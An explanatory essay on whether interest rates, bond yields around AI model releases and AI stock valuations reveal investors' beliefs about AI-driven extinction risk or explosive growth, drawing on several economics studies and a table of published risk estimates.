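The closest evidence about a shared catastrophe comes from the Cold War. Joel Slemrod compared 19 developed countries in the 1980s and found that people tended to save less where they were more afraid of nuclear war. He and Bruce Russett also studied a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. The title of their paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, suggests that people who were less afraid saved more. Chow and colleagues' draft describes the survey as linking greater fear to more saving, which seems to be backwards.

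These findings fit the theory, but they are only correlations, and countries differ in many ways that affect saving. Also, most people who feared a nuclear war probably expected some survivors.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out?

In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) try to isolate the effect of AI news from everything else that moves interest rates. They examine the yields on American government bonds (the interest rates the bonds pay) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if investors had responded to the releases by expecting either faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

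Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and barely changed around the other 13. To test whether the fall could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Yields on most long-term bonds fell further within 15 trading days of a release than around nearly all of the random sets. The evidence is weaker over 30 trading days, when other news has more time to affect yields.

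In their simplest model, with γ = 2, the average release may have led investors to lower either their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs savings.

Both readings are hard to believe when the effects of all 30 releases are added up. Together, the releases would have lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by almost 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate at least that high, or about 25% over a decade, unless they kept getting more worried between releases.

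Andrews and Farboodi also directly test whether fading fear of extinction could be the whole explanation. They compare an ordinary government bond with an inflation-protected one that pays on the same date. If investors put the chance of extinction before that date at 20%, they would pay 20% less for both, and the ratio of the two prices would stay the same. Around the releases, the ratio rose for bonds with nine or more years to run. The rise is only marginally significant, but it suggests that something besides the chance of extinction changed.

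Other economists have proposed explanations in which investors are optimistic about AI and yields fall anyway:

- AI could make shareholders rich while the people who mostly buy safe bonds fall behind. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero.
- AI could enrich people who were already wealthy. They save a larger share of their income, so more money would go into bonds.
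- Faster growth could make it easier for the American government to pay its debts, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Either more growth or more danger could explain the rise.

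### Are AI stocks insurance against AI?

Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, and a government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI. Faster expected growth can also lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. Suppose γ is 2, impatience is 1%, and profits grow as fast as consumption. If expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the interest rate rises from 5% to 21%, and the value of a share falls from about 33 times its yearly dividend to about 9 times.

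Fear of AI can also make AI stocks more expensive. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden advance in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends rise sharply at the same time. Their shares pay most when people most need money, so people will pay extra for them as insurance.

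If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI stocks in the model cost 26.5 times their dividends, and other stocks 13.3 times. If one in five of these advances would kill everyone, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. People pay extra for AI stocks because these can protect them against losing their income to AI. They pay less extra when an advance could cause extinction, because the stocks are useless if nobody survives.

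Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had AI agents write most of the paper and says one of its results, about people blocking AI development, is wrong as stated. The point about insurance doesn't depend on that result, but it is hard to test because AI stocks would also be expensive if investors simply expected large profits.

### What can prices rule out?

The table applies the formula to some of the published estimates. It shows how much each estimate would add to interest rates if every investor believed it and the risk were spread evenly over the period it covers, with no risk afterwards.

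| Estimate of extinction risk | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005 points | 0.005 points |
| AI experts in 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.04 points | 0.04 points |
| Hubinger: at least 10% within a decade | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Williams: 70% within three years | 12 points | 4 points |

Investors as a group clearly don't share Williams's view. But nobody could detect the effect of the first two estimates on bond yields, which often move by more than 0.04 points in a day. The effect of Hubinger's would be large enough to matter, but other forces could easily hide it. Long-term real rates fell for three decades and then rose sharply after the pandemic (Rachel, 2025). Silicon Continent's *r without g* reports an estimate that ageing, inequality and slower growth greatly increased Americans' demand for assets between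 1950 and 2024, which pushed rates down. Government borrowing and borrowing to build data centres push them up. Reuters cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will total $7.6 trillion over five years. Federal Reserve officials disagree about what AI and tariffs are doing to the underlying rate, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026).

A real rate of 2.75% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about extinction risk. If impatience and growth each account for one percentage point, the remaining 0.75 points could reflect a 0.75% annual risk of extinction, or a 20% chance within 30 years. If impatience and growth account for the whole rate, the implied risk is zero.

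Prices also reflect only the beliefs that people trade on. If investors with a tenth of the world's wealth expected a 1% hazard and everyone else expected none, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. In principle, the worried investors could push it higher by betting against long-term bonds. If others came to share their fear and the 30-year rate rose by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its value, and the worried investors would profit. But if everyone died before the others changed their minds, the bet would earn them nothing. The worried investors could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few lenders would give them a large 30-year loan without a house as collateral or a steady income.

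Unlike an investor who correctly predicts extinction, one who correctly predicts rapid growth will be alive to collect the profits. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon than that they see no danger of extinction.
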